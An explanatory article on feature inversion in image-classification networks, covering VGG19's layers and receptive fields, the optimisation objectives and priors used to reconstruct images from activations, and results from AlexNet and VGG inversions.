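# Feature inversion in convolutional networks: how much of the input image survives in intermediate and high layers

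## What does it mean to ask whether an image survives inside a network?

Feature inversion is a technique for studying how much of a picture survives as an image-recognition network processes it. Each layer of the network turns the previous layer's output into a new set of numbers, known as activations or features. Feature inversion takes the activations that a photograph produces at a chosen layer and searches for an image that produces the same ones. If the search returns something close to the photograph, the layer probably still held the information needed to rebuild it. If it returns a blur or a different picture, either the layer had lost some of that information or the search worked poorly.

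The technique in its current form goes back to Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), who asked of an encoded image, in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, "to which extent is it possible to reconstruct the image itself". Engineers at the time designed image encodings largely by trial and error and had only a limited idea of what the encodings contained. The question now matters to neuroscientists too, because many of them reconstruct what a person sees by predicting a network's activations from a brain scan and then turning those activations into a picture. Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024) point out in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* that this second step should return the original picture when given the true activations, and that for some choices of features it does not.

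### How an image classifier works

An image classifier takes a photograph and returns a score for each category on a fixed list. The running example here is VGG19, which Simonyan and Zisserman built at the University of Oxford and described in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014). They trained it on 1.3 million labelled photographs from ImageNet, sorted into 1,000 categories. The name refers to its 19 layers with learned weights, of which 16 are convolutional and three are fully connected. VGG19 is old, but its layers form a single chain with no branches or shortcuts, so "the activations at layer 11" is easy to define.

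The input is a square of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. Users shrink larger photographs to this size first, so finer detail is lost before the first layer, and no inversion method can be expected to recover it. The only other preparation is to subtract the average colour of the training images, which anyone can undo by adding it back.

A **convolutional layer** slides small filters across its input. In VGG19's first layer, each filter covers a patch of 3 by 3 pixels in all three colours, so it has 27 weights. At each position, the network multiplies each pixel value by its weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. The result is large where the patch resembles the pattern in the filter. The layer has 64 filters, so it produces 64 numbers for every pixel position, including those at the edges, because the image is given a border of zeros. Each number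 is the output of one unit, and the grid of outputs from a single filter is a channel. Later convolutional layers do the same to the channels from the previous layer. A filter in the second layer spans 3 by 3 positions in all 64 channels, so it has 576 weights.

A **ReLU** (rectified linear unit) follows each convolution, replacing every negative number with zero and leaving positive ones unchanged. Without a nonlinear step like this, a stack of convolutions would be equivalent to a single linear operation. But the ReLU also discards information that would help in working backwards, since −2 and −50 both become zero. It therefore matters whether a layer is read before or after the ReLU. *Deep image reconstruction from human brain activity*, whose VGG19 set-up Shirakawa and colleagues build on, uses each layer's output immediately after the convolution, with the negative values still in it.

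**Max-pooling** shrinks the grid. VGG19 does it five times, halving the height and width each time. The network divides every channel into 2-by-2 blocks and keeps only the largest of the four numbers in each block, without recording its position. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *How Convolutional Neural Networks See the World*, say the purpose is to reduce redundant data and the work of processing it. Simonyan and Zisserman offset part of the reduction by doubling the number of channels after each pooling, until it reaches 512.

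In a **fully connected layer**, every unit is connected to every number in the layer below. VGG19's first fully connected layer, fc6, has 4,096 units, each connected to all 25,088 numbers that remain after the last pooling. These connections account for about 103 million of the network's 144 million weights. The units in fc6 are no longer arranged in a grid, so a unit's position in the layer doesn't correspond to a position in the image. The last layer, fc8, gives one score per category.

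Training adjusts all these weights so that the right category gets a high score. The objective has no term that rewards keeping the picture.

### VGG19 by stage

Researchers refer to VGG19's layers by name or by order. The name conv4_3 means the third convolutional layer in the fourth stage, where a stage is a run of convolutional layers followed by a pooling layer. Conv4_3 is the 11th convolutional layer overall, conv5_1 the 13th and conv5_3 the 15th. The unit counts below match those listed for each layer in *Inter-individual and inter-site neural code conversion without shared stimuli*, another brain-decoding paper.

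| Stage | Layers, with their order | Grid × channels | Units in each layer | Units after the pooling | Receptive field, first to last layer (pixels across) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | – | 224 × 224 × 3 | 150,528 | – | – |
| conv1 | conv1_1 to conv1_2 (1–2) | 224 × 224 × 64 | 3,211,264 | 802,816 | 3 to 5 |
| conv2 | conv2_1 to conv2_2 (3–4) | 112 × 112 × 128 | 1,605,632 | 401,408 | 10 to 14 |
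| conv3 | conv3_1 to conv3_4 (5–8) | 56 × 56 × 256 | 802,816 | 200,704 | 24 to 48 |
| conv4 | conv4_1 to conv4_4 (9–12) | 28 × 28 × 512 | 401,408 | 100,352 | 68 to 116 |
| conv5 | conv5_1 to conv5_4 (13–16) | 14 × 14 × 512 | 100,352 | 25,088 | 156 to 252 |
| Fully connected | fc6 (17) | none | 4,096 | – | whole image |
| Fully connected | fc7 (18) | none | 4,096 | – | whole image |
| Fully connected | fc8 (19) | none | 1,000 | – | whole image |

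In VGG19, only the upper layers have fewer values than the input image. The first layer outputs 21 times as many values as the image contains. The count falls from stage to stage but stays above the input's 150,528 through conv4_4, and the fourth pooling then cuts it from 401,408 to 100,352. The conv5 layers have two-thirds as many values as the image, and fc6 has less than 3 percent as many. From the fourth pooling on, no continuous function could give every conceivable image its own set of activations. That limit may not apply to photographs, which are a very small part of the conceivable images.

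### Receptive fields

The last column of the table gives the receptive field, the region of the input image that can affect one unit. A unit in conv1_1 depends on a patch 3 pixels wide. A unit in conv1_2 depends on a 3 by 3 block of conv1_1 units, whose overlapping patches cover an area 5 pixels wide. The field continues to grow with each convolution, and grows faster after each pooling layer because the patches of neighbouring units are then further apart in the image.

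Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive a formula for networks that form a single chain:

r = 1 + Σ (kₗ − 1) × (s₁ × s₂ × … × sₗ₋₁)

Here r is the width of the field in pixels, kₗ is the width of the filter or pooling block at step l, and s is the stride, the distance the filter or block moves between positions. The sum runs over all steps up to the given layer. VGG19's convolutions have width 3 and stride 1, and its poolings have width 2 and stride 2. Each convolution therefore adds 2 pixels to the field in the first stage, 4 in the second, 8 in the third, 16 in the fourth and 32 in the fifth, while the poolings between the stages add 1, 2, 4 and 8. The field is 24 pixels wide at conv3_1, 100 at conv4_3, 156 at conv5_1 and 220 at conv5_3. At conv5_4 it is 252 pixels wide, which is wider than the image, and the excess falls on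 the border of zeros.

Published tables can mislead here because many describe VGG16, which has three fewer convolutional layers but uses the same layer names. *Visualizing and Comparing Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014), for instance, gives 92 pixels for conv4_3. That is correct for VGG16, where conv4_3 is the tenth layer.

These widths are also upper limits. They cover every pixel that can affect a unit, but some of those pixels affect it much more than others. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that influence follows a bell curve and that the effective receptive field, where pixels have real influence, fills only a fraction of the theoretical one. This happens because, as Araujo and colleagues explain, a pixel near the centre of the field has more paths through the network to the unit than a pixel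 near the edge. Mahendran and Vedaldi had already seen the effect in AlexNet, an earlier classifier with five convolutional layers. They inverted only the central 5 by 5 block of positions in each layer, and in some layers the part of the picture they recovered was much smaller than the theoretical field.

### The claim under test

Feature inversion can test the claim that layers with large receptive fields discard pixel-level detail. The claim sounds plausible because each unit in conv4_3 reduces a window of 100 by 100 pixels to one number, and the three pooling layers before it each discard three of every four values.

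Shirakawa and colleagues call this a common narrative and dispute it, citing images they recovered from VGG19's upper convolutional layers. "Discard" has a strict sense and some looser ones, and whether such images count against the claim depends on which is meant.

### Preimages

In the strict sense, a layer discards the differences between images that it maps to the same activations. If Φ is the function that takes an image x to its activations at some layer, and Φ₀ is the activations of one particular photograph, then any image x with Φ(x) = Φ₀ is a preimage of Φ₀. The photograph itself is always a preimage, and the layer has discarded whatever distinguishes it from any others. If no two images have the same activations, Φ is one-to-one and the layer has discarded nothing.

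Individually, ReLU and max-pooling are not one-to-one. A max-pooling block that contains 7, 2, 5 and 1 outputs 7, and so does a block of four 7s. Two photographs that differ in one such block may still have different activations, since the same pixels also feed dozens or hundreds of other channels. But the set of preimages, the images that produce the same activations, can only stay the same or grow with depth. If two images have identical activations at one layer, they also have identical activations at every later layer, because later layers depend only on that layer's output.

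Designers of a classifier want it to discard some information about the image. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2015) notes that an encoding that stays the same when the lighting or viewpoint changes has lost that information. Mahendran and Vedaldi wanted to map this loss, so they looked for images that differ from the original but share its activations. They therefore scored their results by feature error, the mismatch between two sets of activations. Measuring whether pixel detail survives requires the image error, the mismatch between the two pictures. If a search finds an image that looks nothing like the original but produces nearly the same activations, the feature error is close to zero while the image error is large.

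### Three senses of recovery

*Exact recovery* means getting back all 150,528 input numbers. Image files normally store each one as a whole number from 0 to 255, so in practice the result has to match after rounding. This requires a layer that is one-to-one on the images in question, meaning that no two of them produce the same activations, and a search good enough to find the one image that fits. Even with a one-to-one layer, two very different photographs might produce activations that differ only in the sixth decimal place, and no realistic search could then determine which of them was the input.

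*Recovery within a tolerance* means recovering an image whose error stays below some limit. Whether an image passes depends on both the limit and how the error is measured. A photograph of a brick wall shifted sideways by one pixel looks the same to a person, but a pixel-by-pixel comparison gives a large error along every edge. A generous limit can accept a blurred copy, which is what one would expect from a layer that had lost its pixel-level detail. Shirakawa and colleagues describe their recovered images as having "reasonable accuracy", which implies recovery within a tolerance but doesn't specify the limit.

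*Recovery with an image prior* uses an assumption about what images look like to choose among the preimages. Suppose a layer records only the average of two neighbouring pixels, which is 100. The pixels could be 100 and 100, 0 and 200, or many other pairs. A prior that favours similar neighbouring pixels picks 100 and 100. If the original pixels were both 100, as in a patch of clear sky, the recovery is perfect, even though the activations did not determine either pixel's value. If they were 0 and 200, as at a sharp edge between dark and light, the recovery is wrong but its feature error is still zero.

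Using a prior is legitimate in itself. An assumption that holds for nearly all photographs narrows the search from all possible images to photographs, and a layer's activations may be enough to identify the input within that smaller set even if they are not enough without the prior. Mahendran and Vedaldi said that they expected classifiers to discard low-level image information and that they used priors to restore part of it. But a prior changes what one can conclude from the result, because a crisp edge may have come from the activations or from the assumption. Almost all published inversions have this problem. Even in their simplest test on VGG19, where they adjusted the pixels directly, Shirakawa and colleagues added a total variation penalty, which favours images whose neighbouring pixels are alike.

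## How does optimisation recover an image from a layer's activations?

Feature inversion adjusts the image while holding the network's weights fixed, the reverse of training. Both use gradient descent, which lowers an error through many small changes, each in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Mahendran and Vedaldi argued that this can work for inversion even through a long chain of nonlinear layers, where it may look hopeless, because gradient descent already succeeds in training such networks, which is arguably the harder task.

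### The search step by step

1. Run the photograph through the network as far as the chosen layer and record the activations, Φ₀. For VGG19's conv4_3 these are 401,408 numbers. The search makes no further use of the photograph.
2. Fill an image x with random noise.
3. Run x through the network to the same layer, which gives Φ(x).
4. Measure the mismatch: subtract Φ₀ from Φ(x), square the differences and add them up.
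5. Compute the gradient, which gives, for every pixel value in x, how fast the mismatch would change if that value rose slightly.
6. Move every pixel value a small distance in the direction that lowers the mismatch, and go back to step 3.

Step 5 uses backpropagation, the method that also makes training practical, to compute how each of the 150,528 pixel values affects the mismatch in one backward pass. Nudging each value in turn and rerunning the network each time would be very slow. Backpropagation starts from the mismatch at each unit of the chosen layer and works down towards the pixels, multiplying at each convolution by the same weights that the forward pass used. A ReLU passes the signal on where its input was positive and blocks it elsewhere. A max-pooling block sends the whole signal to the position that held the largest of its four input values.

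Those positions come from the current image x. The target activations don't record where the photograph's largest values were, so the search must recover those locations indirectly. An earlier visualisation method, Zeiler and Fergus's DeConvNet, copied the positions from the forward run and so, as Mahendran and Vedaldi point out, used information beyond the layer's own output. They start their search from noise so that the target activations are the only information in it specific to the photograph.

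The method can invert any encoding that has usable derivatives. Mahendran and Vedaldi rebuilt HOG and SIFT, two hand-designed encodings that predate deep learning, as small convolutional networks so that backpropagation would work on them.

### A two-pixel example

Suppose an image has only two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and a layer has a single unit that outputs ReLU(x₁ + x₂). The original image is (3, 1), so the target activation is 4. The search starts from (1, 0), where the unit outputs 1.

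The mismatch is (x₁ + x₂ − 4)², and its slope with respect to either pixel is 2(x₁ + x₂ − 4). The slope starts at −6, so raising either pixel lowers the mismatch. With a step size of 0.1, both pixels rise by 0.6. The unit now outputs 2.2 and the slope is −3.6, so the next rise is 0.36. The middle column below shows this search, and the right-hand column shows a second search that adds a smoothness penalty of (x₁ − x₂)² to the mismatch.

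| Step | Unit's output in both searches | Mismatch only | With smoothness penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 1 | 2.2 | (1.6, 0.6) | (1.4, 0.8) |
| 2 | 2.92 | (1.96, 0.96) | (1.64, 1.28) |
| 3 | 3.352 | (2.176, 1.176) | (1.784, 1.568) |
| End | 4 | (2.5, 1.5) | (2, 2) |

Both searches reach the target exactly, but neither returns the original. The unit responds only to the sum of the pixels, so reducing the mismatch changes both pixels equally and leaves the difference between them unchanged. The first search therefore keeps its starting difference of 1. Had it started from (2, 0), it would have ended at the original, (3, 1), but only by luck. The second search ends at (2, 2) from either starting point because the penalty removes the difference. Here the penalty makes the picture worse, leaving each pixel off by 1 instead of 0.5.

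A search that starts at a third point, (−1, 0), fails for a different reason. The sum there is negative, so the ReLU outputs zero and blocks the gradient, and the search never moves. A real layer has thousands of units, and some are nearly always active, so a complete stall is unlikely. But the search can still get stuck in a local minimum before it reaches a good match.

The feature error helps explain why a reconstruction is wrong, and checking it doesn't require the original photograph. If the error stays high, the search has failed, and the result doesn't show what the layer holds. If the error falls close to zero and the picture is still wrong, the activations barely distinguish that picture from the original, or don't distinguish them at all.

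Search quality can make a large difference. Vondrick and colleagues trained an inverse for HOG, called HOGgle, and also tried a direct search, which did no better. On 100 test photographs, HOGgle's average feature error was 66 percent of the typical distance between the encodings of different photographs. Mahendran and Vedaldi reduced the error to 28 percent with their own search on HOG, which they credit to their choice of prior and their ability to compute derivatives. Someone who saw only the earlier results could easily have underestimated how much information HOG retains.

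### Mahendran and Vedaldi's objective

A real layer constrains the image far more tightly than one sum does, but matching its activations can still lead to images that no camera would produce. Mahendran and Vedaldi therefore added two penalties to the mismatch. Their search minimises

E(x) = ‖Φ(σx) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖² + λ_α R_α(x) + λ_V R_V(x)

where ‖ ‖² means the sum of the squares of all the numbers inside. The first term is the feature error. The second, the alpha-norm, keeps pixel values within a plausible range, and the third is the total variation penalty. The two λ values set how much each penalty counts.

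Dividing by ‖Φ₀‖² puts every layer on the same scale, whether it has 1,000 units or three million. An exact match scores 0, and an image that produced no activation would score 1. The factor σ is the average size of a natural image, where size is the square root of the sum of squared pixel values. The search adjusts an image of size about 1 and multiplies it by σ before running the network, because the network's first layers are suited to pixel values in the normal range.

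#### The alpha-norm

The alpha-norm adds up the pixel values after raising each to a high power:

R_α(x) = Σ |xᵢ|^α, with α = 6

Pixel values are measured from the average colour, so zero is a neutral pixel. Raising them to the sixth power makes the penalty almost flat for ordinary values and very steep for extreme ones. A pixel twice as far from zero as another is penalised 64 times as much. Without such a limit, pixel values can drift, particularly in networks with normalisation layers. Mahendran and Vedaldi note that multiplying the whole image by a constant leaves the output of these networks unchanged.

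#### Total variation

Total variation compares each pixel with its neighbour to the right and its neighbour below:

R_V(x) = Σ [(xᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − xᵢ,ⱼ)² + (xᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − xᵢ,ⱼ)²]^(β/2)

For colour images, the search sums this penalty over the three channels. The exponent β controls how the penalty treats large differences. The penalty for a change in brightness is proportional to the size of the change at β = 1, the standard form, and to its square at β = 2. Only the β = 1 form is strictly total variation, and Mahendran and Vedaldi later acknowledged that their β = 2 version is a quadratic penalty.

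With β = 1, Mahendran and Vedaldi found that isolated bright or dark dots, which they call spikes, appeared in their reconstructions. They trace the dots to subsampling, which max-pooling also causes. Subsampling leaves the activations with a strong hold on the image at some points and a weak one in between, and the penalty decides how to fill the gaps. Suppose the activations require one pixel to be 10 units brighter than a flat background. The search can leave that pixel on its own, or it can soften the change by raising its four neighbours to 2.5:

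| | Cost at β = 1 | Cost at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One pixel at 10, all others at 0 | 34 | 400 |
| One pixel at 10, its four neighbours at 2.5 | 47 | 300 |

At β = 1, a lone spike has a lower penalty than a wider, gentler bump. Along any single line of pixels, the two would have the same penalty, because only the total rise and fall counts. In two dimensions, though, the wider bump has a longer boundary, which increases its penalty. At β = 2, the bump has the lower penalty, so the spikes disappear.

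The same squaring blurs real edges. Suppose brightness jumps by 100 between one pixel and the next. At β = 1, the penalty for each row of pixels that crosses this edge is 100, whether the change is sudden or gradual. At β = 2, the penalty per row is 10,000 for a sudden jump, but 4 × 25² = 2,500 if the change is spread over four equal steps. This favours blurred edges, and Mahendran and Vedaldi describe the results at β = 2 as washed out. Exponents below 1 better match the statistics of real photographs, which have many flat areas and a few sharp edges, but they make the spikes worse. Mahendran and Vedaldi accepted the blur and used β = 2 in their experiments.

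#### Balancing the terms

A penalty must be strong enough to have an effect, but not so strong that it overrides the activations. Mahendran and Vedaldi start by choosing weights that make each term about 1 for a realistic picture. One of these weights, λ_α, is 216 million, but only because the search works on an image scaled to size 1. A typical pixel value is then around 0.0025, and its sixth power is less than 10⁻¹⁵.

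They compared total variation weights of 0.5, 5 and 50, looking at both the feature errors and the pictures. They chose 0.5 for the early steps of AlexNet, 5 for the middle ones and 50 from the fifth convolutional layer up. Raising the weight from 0.5 to 50 increases the average feature error from 10 to 41 percent at AlexNet's first layer, but only from 5.3 to 8.5 percent at its last. They judged the last layer's pictures easier to interpret at the higher weight.

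The smoothness penalty has a hundred times more weight in the images reconstructed from the top layers than in those from the bottom layers, so it may cause some of the blur that increases with depth.

In their follow-up paper, Mahendran and Vedaldi use one set of defaults for almost everything. They rescale both penalties by values typical of photographs and keep a single adjustable weight, C, which multiplies the feature error. They also add a hard limit on how far any pixel can differ from the average colour. The limit alone wasn't enough, because without the alpha-norm many pixels ended up at the limit.

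The follow-up paper also adds jitter, which shifts the image by a few random pixels before each forward pass. The idea comes from Google's "inceptionism" images. Because the image has to match the activations reasonably well at many small offsets, jitter works like a prior, though it isn't a term in the formula. Mahendran and Vedaldi say it counteracts the heavy subsampling in a network's early layers and generally gives crisper pictures.

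### Momentum and step size

Plain gradient descent uses only the current gradient. On an objective like this one it can swing back and forth across a steep direction while barely advancing along a shallow one. Mahendran and Vedaldi add momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next:

μₜ₊₁ = 0.9 μₜ − η ∇E(xₜ), xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + μₜ

Here ∇E is the gradient, η is the learning rate and μ is the accumulated step. Steps build up to ten times their original size if the gradient keeps pointing the same way, and largely cancel out if it flips sign every time. The search runs for a few hundred steps, then continues at a tenth of the learning rate until the image stops changing.

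In the follow-up paper, Mahendran and Vedaldi also give each pixel value its own step size by dividing a base step size by the recent size of that value's gradients. Pixels with small gradients then still change at a useful speed. They call 300 steps a conservative choice that worked for every encoding they tested. When they use jitter, they switch it off at the end and run 50 more steps at a tenth of the base step size. They tried L-BFGS, which estimates the curvature of the objective as well as its slope, but early tests showed no significant benefit for inversion.

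### Searching through a generator

Instead of adjusting pixels directly, the search can adjust the inputs or weights of a second network that produces the image. In Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, the image is x = g(z), where g is the generator and z stands for whatever numbers the search is free to change. Each step is

z ← z − η ∇_z L(Φ(g(z)), Φ₀)

where L is the feature error. The forward pass now runs from z through the generator to the image, and from there through the classifier to the chosen layer. Backpropagation follows the same route in reverse. When it reaches the pixels it continues down into the generator, and the step changes z. The pixels change only because z does.

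In the two-pixel example, suppose a generator has a single input z and always outputs (3z, z), perhaps because the left pixel was three times as bright as the right in all its training images. The sum is 4z, so matching the target of 4 requires z = 1, and the search returns (3, 1), the original. But if the original had been (2, 2), the target would also have been 4, and the search would still have returned (3, 1), with a feature error of zero.

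The search also needs a smaller step size. A step of 0.1 worked well on the pixels, but it is too large with this generator because one change to z moves both pixels, and moves one of them three times as far. Starting from z = 0.25, the first step overshoots to 2.65 and the second goes back to −2.63. The sum of the pixels is then negative, so the ReLU blocks the gradient and the search stalls. With a step of 0.01, the search converges.

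#### Pretrained generators

When the generator is pretrained, its weights stay fixed and the optimisation adjusts only its input code, z. The search can return only images that the generator can produce, a range shaped by its training on photographs. Shirakawa and colleagues used this set-up for their third VGG19 test, with the generator from *Deep image reconstruction from human brain activity*.

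Onoo and colleagues deliberately avoided pretrained generators, including GANs and diffusion models, because biases from the training photographs could enter the result.

A trained inverse network turns activations into an image in one pass, without an optimisation search. *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (Dosovitskiy and Brox, 2016) describes such a generator for AlexNet.

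#### The deep image prior

Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2017), in *Deep Image Prior*, use an untrained generator f with random initial weights θ and a fixed input z of random noise. They adjust the weights until the output image produces the target activations Φ₀, by minimising ‖Φ(f_θ(z)) − Φ₀‖². Onoo and colleagues use the same method but use z for the weights rather than the input. Shirakawa and colleagues adjust both the weights and the input.

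For inversion, the noise input has 32 channels and the same height and width as the image. The generator is an "hourglass" network whose convolutions shrink the grid over six levels and then enlarge it again. Some thin skip connections link the shrinking half to the enlarging half. The objective has no total variation penalty or other explicit prior.

The generator restricts the search because of the route that gradient descent takes through its weights. Ulyanov and colleagues acknowledge that the generator can fit almost any image, since their default version has two million weights, 13 times as many numbers as a VGG19 input image contains. They demonstrated the restriction by fitting the generator directly to four targets: a photograph, the same photograph with noise added, the photograph with its pixels shuffled, and pure noise. The error fell quickly for the first two and much more slowly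 for the others. After a limited number of steps, the weights are still fairly close to their random starting values, and the images within reach have local structure like that of photographs. Ulyanov and colleagues suspect that this comes from convolution, which applies the same filters everywhere and so tends to repeat similar structures across the image.

When the generator is denoising a photograph, the user has to stop it early, because with enough steps it will reproduce the noise too. But when it is inverting a photograph's exact activations, the photograph has a feature error of zero, so reducing the error doesn't in itself lead away from the photograph. The early-stopping problem returns when the target activations are inaccurate, as they are when researchers predict them from a brain scan, because the photograph then no longer matches the target exactly.

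This search can also be unstable. Ulyanov and colleagues saw the error jump and the image blur as the fit became close. To fix this, they compared the error from one step to the next and went back to the previous weights whenever it rose by more than a set amount.

### Settings and computing cost

The searches differ in what they adjust and in how long they run:

| Search | Numbers adjusted | Prior | Optimiser and learning rate | Steps |
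|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahendran and Vedaldi, first paper | Pixels | Alpha-norm, total variation | Gradient descent with momentum 0.9 | A few hundred at each learning rate |
| Mahendran and Vedaldi, follow-up | Pixels | The same, with a hard pixel limit and optional jitter | Gradient descent with momentum and a step size per pixel value | 300, or 350 with jitter |
| Ulyanov and colleagues | Generator weights | Deep image prior | Adam, 0.001 | 3,100 for AlexNet, 10,000 for VGG19 |
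| Onoo and colleagues, main experiments | Generator weights | Deep image prior | AdamW, 0.0001, falling to zero | 10,000 |
| Onoo and colleagues, comparison | Pixels | No explicit prior | AdamW, 0.01, falling to zero | 10,000 |

Adam combines momentum with a separate step size for each number it optimises, so each one moves by roughly the learning rate at every step, however steep the slope. AdamW, a variant, also shrinks every number slightly towards zero at each step. Onoo and colleagues kept the software's other default settings, which include this shrinking. Even their raw-pixel search therefore pulls pixel values slightly towards zero, though nothing in it encourages smooth images.

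The learning rate used with the generator is a hundred times lower than the one used on raw pixels. This is probably because each weight affects many pixels and the search changes a very large number of weights at once, the same reason as in the two-pixel example.

Nearly all the computing time goes into running the network forwards and backwards rather than calculating the penalties, so deeper layers take longer. Mahendran and Vedaldi needed a few seconds on an ordinary processor for the lowest layers and a few minutes for the highest, and a graphics processor (GPU) cut this by a factor of ten or more. The deep image prior also has to run the generator and needs many more steps. Ulyanov and colleagues report several minutes of GPU time per image.

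Onoo and colleagues report that recovering one photograph from one VGG19 layer takes about 20 minutes and 10 gigabytes of memory on an Nvidia V100, a data-centre GPU from 2017. That run includes ten parallel searches, each with a different amount of noise added to the target activations. Their main VGG19 experiment covers 64 photographs and all 16 convolutional layers, which would take a single V100 about two weeks at that rate. They spread the work over many newer GPUs.

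## What did the first inversions of classification networks show?

Mahendran and Vedaldi's 2014 paper was the first to apply the search to a modern classification network, AlexNet, which had brought convolutional networks into mainstream computer vision two years earlier. AlexNet samples the image more coarsely than VGG19. Its first filters are 11 pixels wide and move four pixels at a time, so the first layer produces outputs at only about one in 16 pixel positions. After the first pooling, AlexNet has 69,984 values, less than half of the 154,587 in its input image. VGG19 has more values than its input until the fourth pooling.

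### AlexNet layer by layer

Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted AlexNet after each of its 20 processing steps, counting every convolution, ReLU, pooling and normalisation separately. They used 100 photographs from ImageNet's validation set, which the network had not been trained on, and ran the search at three strengths of the smoothness penalty.

Inverting the first few layers produced almost the original photograph, and Mahendran and Vedaldi call these layers "essentially an invertible code of the image". The reconstructions stayed "photographically faithful" through all five convolutional layers, though they became fuzzier with depth. Inverting the fully connected layers produced parts similar but not identical to those in the photograph, often in the wrong places. The reconstructions of a flamingo photograph from the last two layers showed several copies of the bird or its parts, at different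 positions and sizes.

One test image was an abstract pattern that fits none of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Its distinctive features still appeared in the reconstructions from every layer, so even the deepest activations hold visual information that has little to do with naming objects.

AlexNet's early channels form two groups that don't exchange information until after the second normalisation step. When Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted each group separately, one produced mostly blurred colour and the other mostly sharp differences in brightness, a split that nobody had designed into the network.

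### Why the last layer has the lowest error

Mahendran and Vedaldi also measured the feature error of their reconstructions, on the same scale as for HOG, where 100 percent is the typical distance between the activations of different photographs. These are their averages for eight of the 20 steps:

| Step | Numbers in the layer | Weakest penalty | Middle | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
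| conv1 | 290,400 | 10.0 | 20.2 | 40.8 |
| First pooling | 69,984 | 21.9 | 30.3 | 54.1 |
| conv3 | 64,896 | 14.5 | 14.4 | 25.6 |
| conv5 | 43,264 | 12.6 | 15.4 | 25.7 |
| Last pooling | 9,216 | 16.6 | 15.5 | 19.0 |
| fc6 | 4,096 | 12.4 | 14.2 | 18.6 |
| fc7 | 4,096 | 12.8 | 15.4 | 17.1 |
| fc8 | 1,000 | 5.3 | 5.9 | 8.5 |

If feature error measured how much of the image survives, fc8 would preserve it best. Yet fc8 gave the least faithful pictures of all.

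The size of the layers explains much of this. At conv1, the search adjusts 154,587 pixel values to match 290,400 activations, almost two targets per pixel value. At fc8 there are only 1,000 targets, one for every 155 pixel values, so an image can be mostly wrong and still match them. The smoothness penalty widens the difference because it blurs sharp edges, which conv1 responds to. Blurring them changes conv1's activations a lot but barely changes fc8's. The percentages are also on a different scale at each layer, because each is relative to the typical distance between photographs in that layer's activations.

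The weakest penalty reduced the feature error at fc8 to 5.3 percent, but the reconstructed images had "barely any resemblance to a natural image". Mahendran and Vedaldi concluded that such networks have many "non-natural confounders", images that look nothing like a photograph but produce nearly the same activations as one.

Mahendran and Vedaldi's paper gives no image errors, but *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*, by Dosovitskiy and Brox, does. It compares the earlier paper's pictures with the original photographs pixel by pixel, on a scale where 100 percent is the average distance between two different test photographs. Between the last pooling layer and fc8, the feature error fell from 19 to 9 percent while the image error rose from 71 to 84 percent. A low feature error means that the search found a good match for the features, not that much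 of the image survives.

That caution still applies because researchers still use the method. *Hypersolid* (2026), for example, visualises what its representations retain by matching activations, using a total variation penalty and jitter.

### The VGG networks

In their follow-up paper, Mahendran and Vedaldi first tested whether the AlexNet reconstructions were sound. They inverted 24 photographs from 24 random starting points each. Except at the strongest penalty, the feature errors for a photograph varied little, with a standard deviation of about 0.02 or less. The reconstructions therefore differed because the layer represents different images similarly, not because some searches had failed. With a suitable penalty at each layer, AlexNet in most cases gave at least 80 percent of the reconstructions the same label as the original, including some reconstructions that looked scrambled to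 a person.

Thirteen people judged which of two reconstructions was easier to understand. They preferred at least some smoothing at all four layers tested, and strong smoothing at the deepest. This supports using the smoothing penalty to make reconstructions readable, though readable reconstructions are not necessarily accurate.

The new networks were VGG-M, which resembles AlexNet but has smaller and more closely spaced filters, and VGG-16, which is slightly shallower than VGG-19. The evidence for these two networks is a small set of pictures. The image became abstract much more gradually in VGG-16. Reconstructions of a red fox from conv5_1, conv5_2 and conv5_3 looked about as abstract as those from AlexNet's last convolutional layer, although VGG-16 has many more layers before that point. They also preserved finer details, such as the fox's eyes and nose, more accurately than VGG-M's reconstructions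 from the same stage.

Repeated searches showed where the detail became uncertain. In reconstructions from conv5_2, a spoonbill's legs were in slightly different positions each time. Reconstructions of an abstract artwork kept its texture, but the corners, edges and coloured patches differed in every version. At fc7, reconstructions of the spoonbill and of a monkey contained multiple copies of the animal or its parts. The search also made the monkey's eye about 20 percent bigger than in the photograph, and the patches in the artwork about 70 percent bigger.

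These layers are hard to compare directly because Mahendran and Vedaldi gave the image prior more influence in the upper ones, as they had with AlexNet. Here they did this by lowering the weight on the feature error from 300 at conv4_3 to 20 at conv5_3 and 1 in the fully connected layers.

### Training a network to predict the image

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Convolutional Networks with Convolutional Networks*, replaced Mahendran and Vedaldi's search with a second network that predicts the photograph from the activations. They trained a separate network for each layer of AlexNet on the ImageNet training photographs, adjusting its weights to reduce the squared difference between the predicted and real pixels. The network for fc8 passes the 1,000 activations through three fully connected layers, arranges the result as a 4 by 4 grid and doubles the grid's width and height five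 times to produce a picture of 128 by 128 pixels. Once trained, it takes about 5 milliseconds per image, compared with 6 seconds for the search.

#### Why the predictions are blurred

Suppose we can tell from the activations that a black image contains one white dot, but can only narrow its location to three equally likely pixels. Let black be 0 and white be 1. A network that always draws the dot at one of the three pixels is right a third of the time and otherwise gets two pixels wrong by 1 each, so its average squared error is 2/3 × 2 = 4/3. If it instead sets all three pixels to 1/3, a dark grey, the image is never correct, but the squared error is always (2/3)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)² = 2/3, half as much.

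In general, the prediction f(Φ₀) with the lowest expected squared error is the average of all the photographs that could have produced the activations, weighted by how likely each one is:

f(Φ₀) = E[x | Φ(x) = Φ₀]

The expected pre-image, as Dosovitskiy and Brox call it, is the average of the photographs compatible with a given set of activations. It is sharp where those photographs are alike and blurred where they differ. If the prediction network has learned its task well, the blur therefore shows what the activations leave undetermined.

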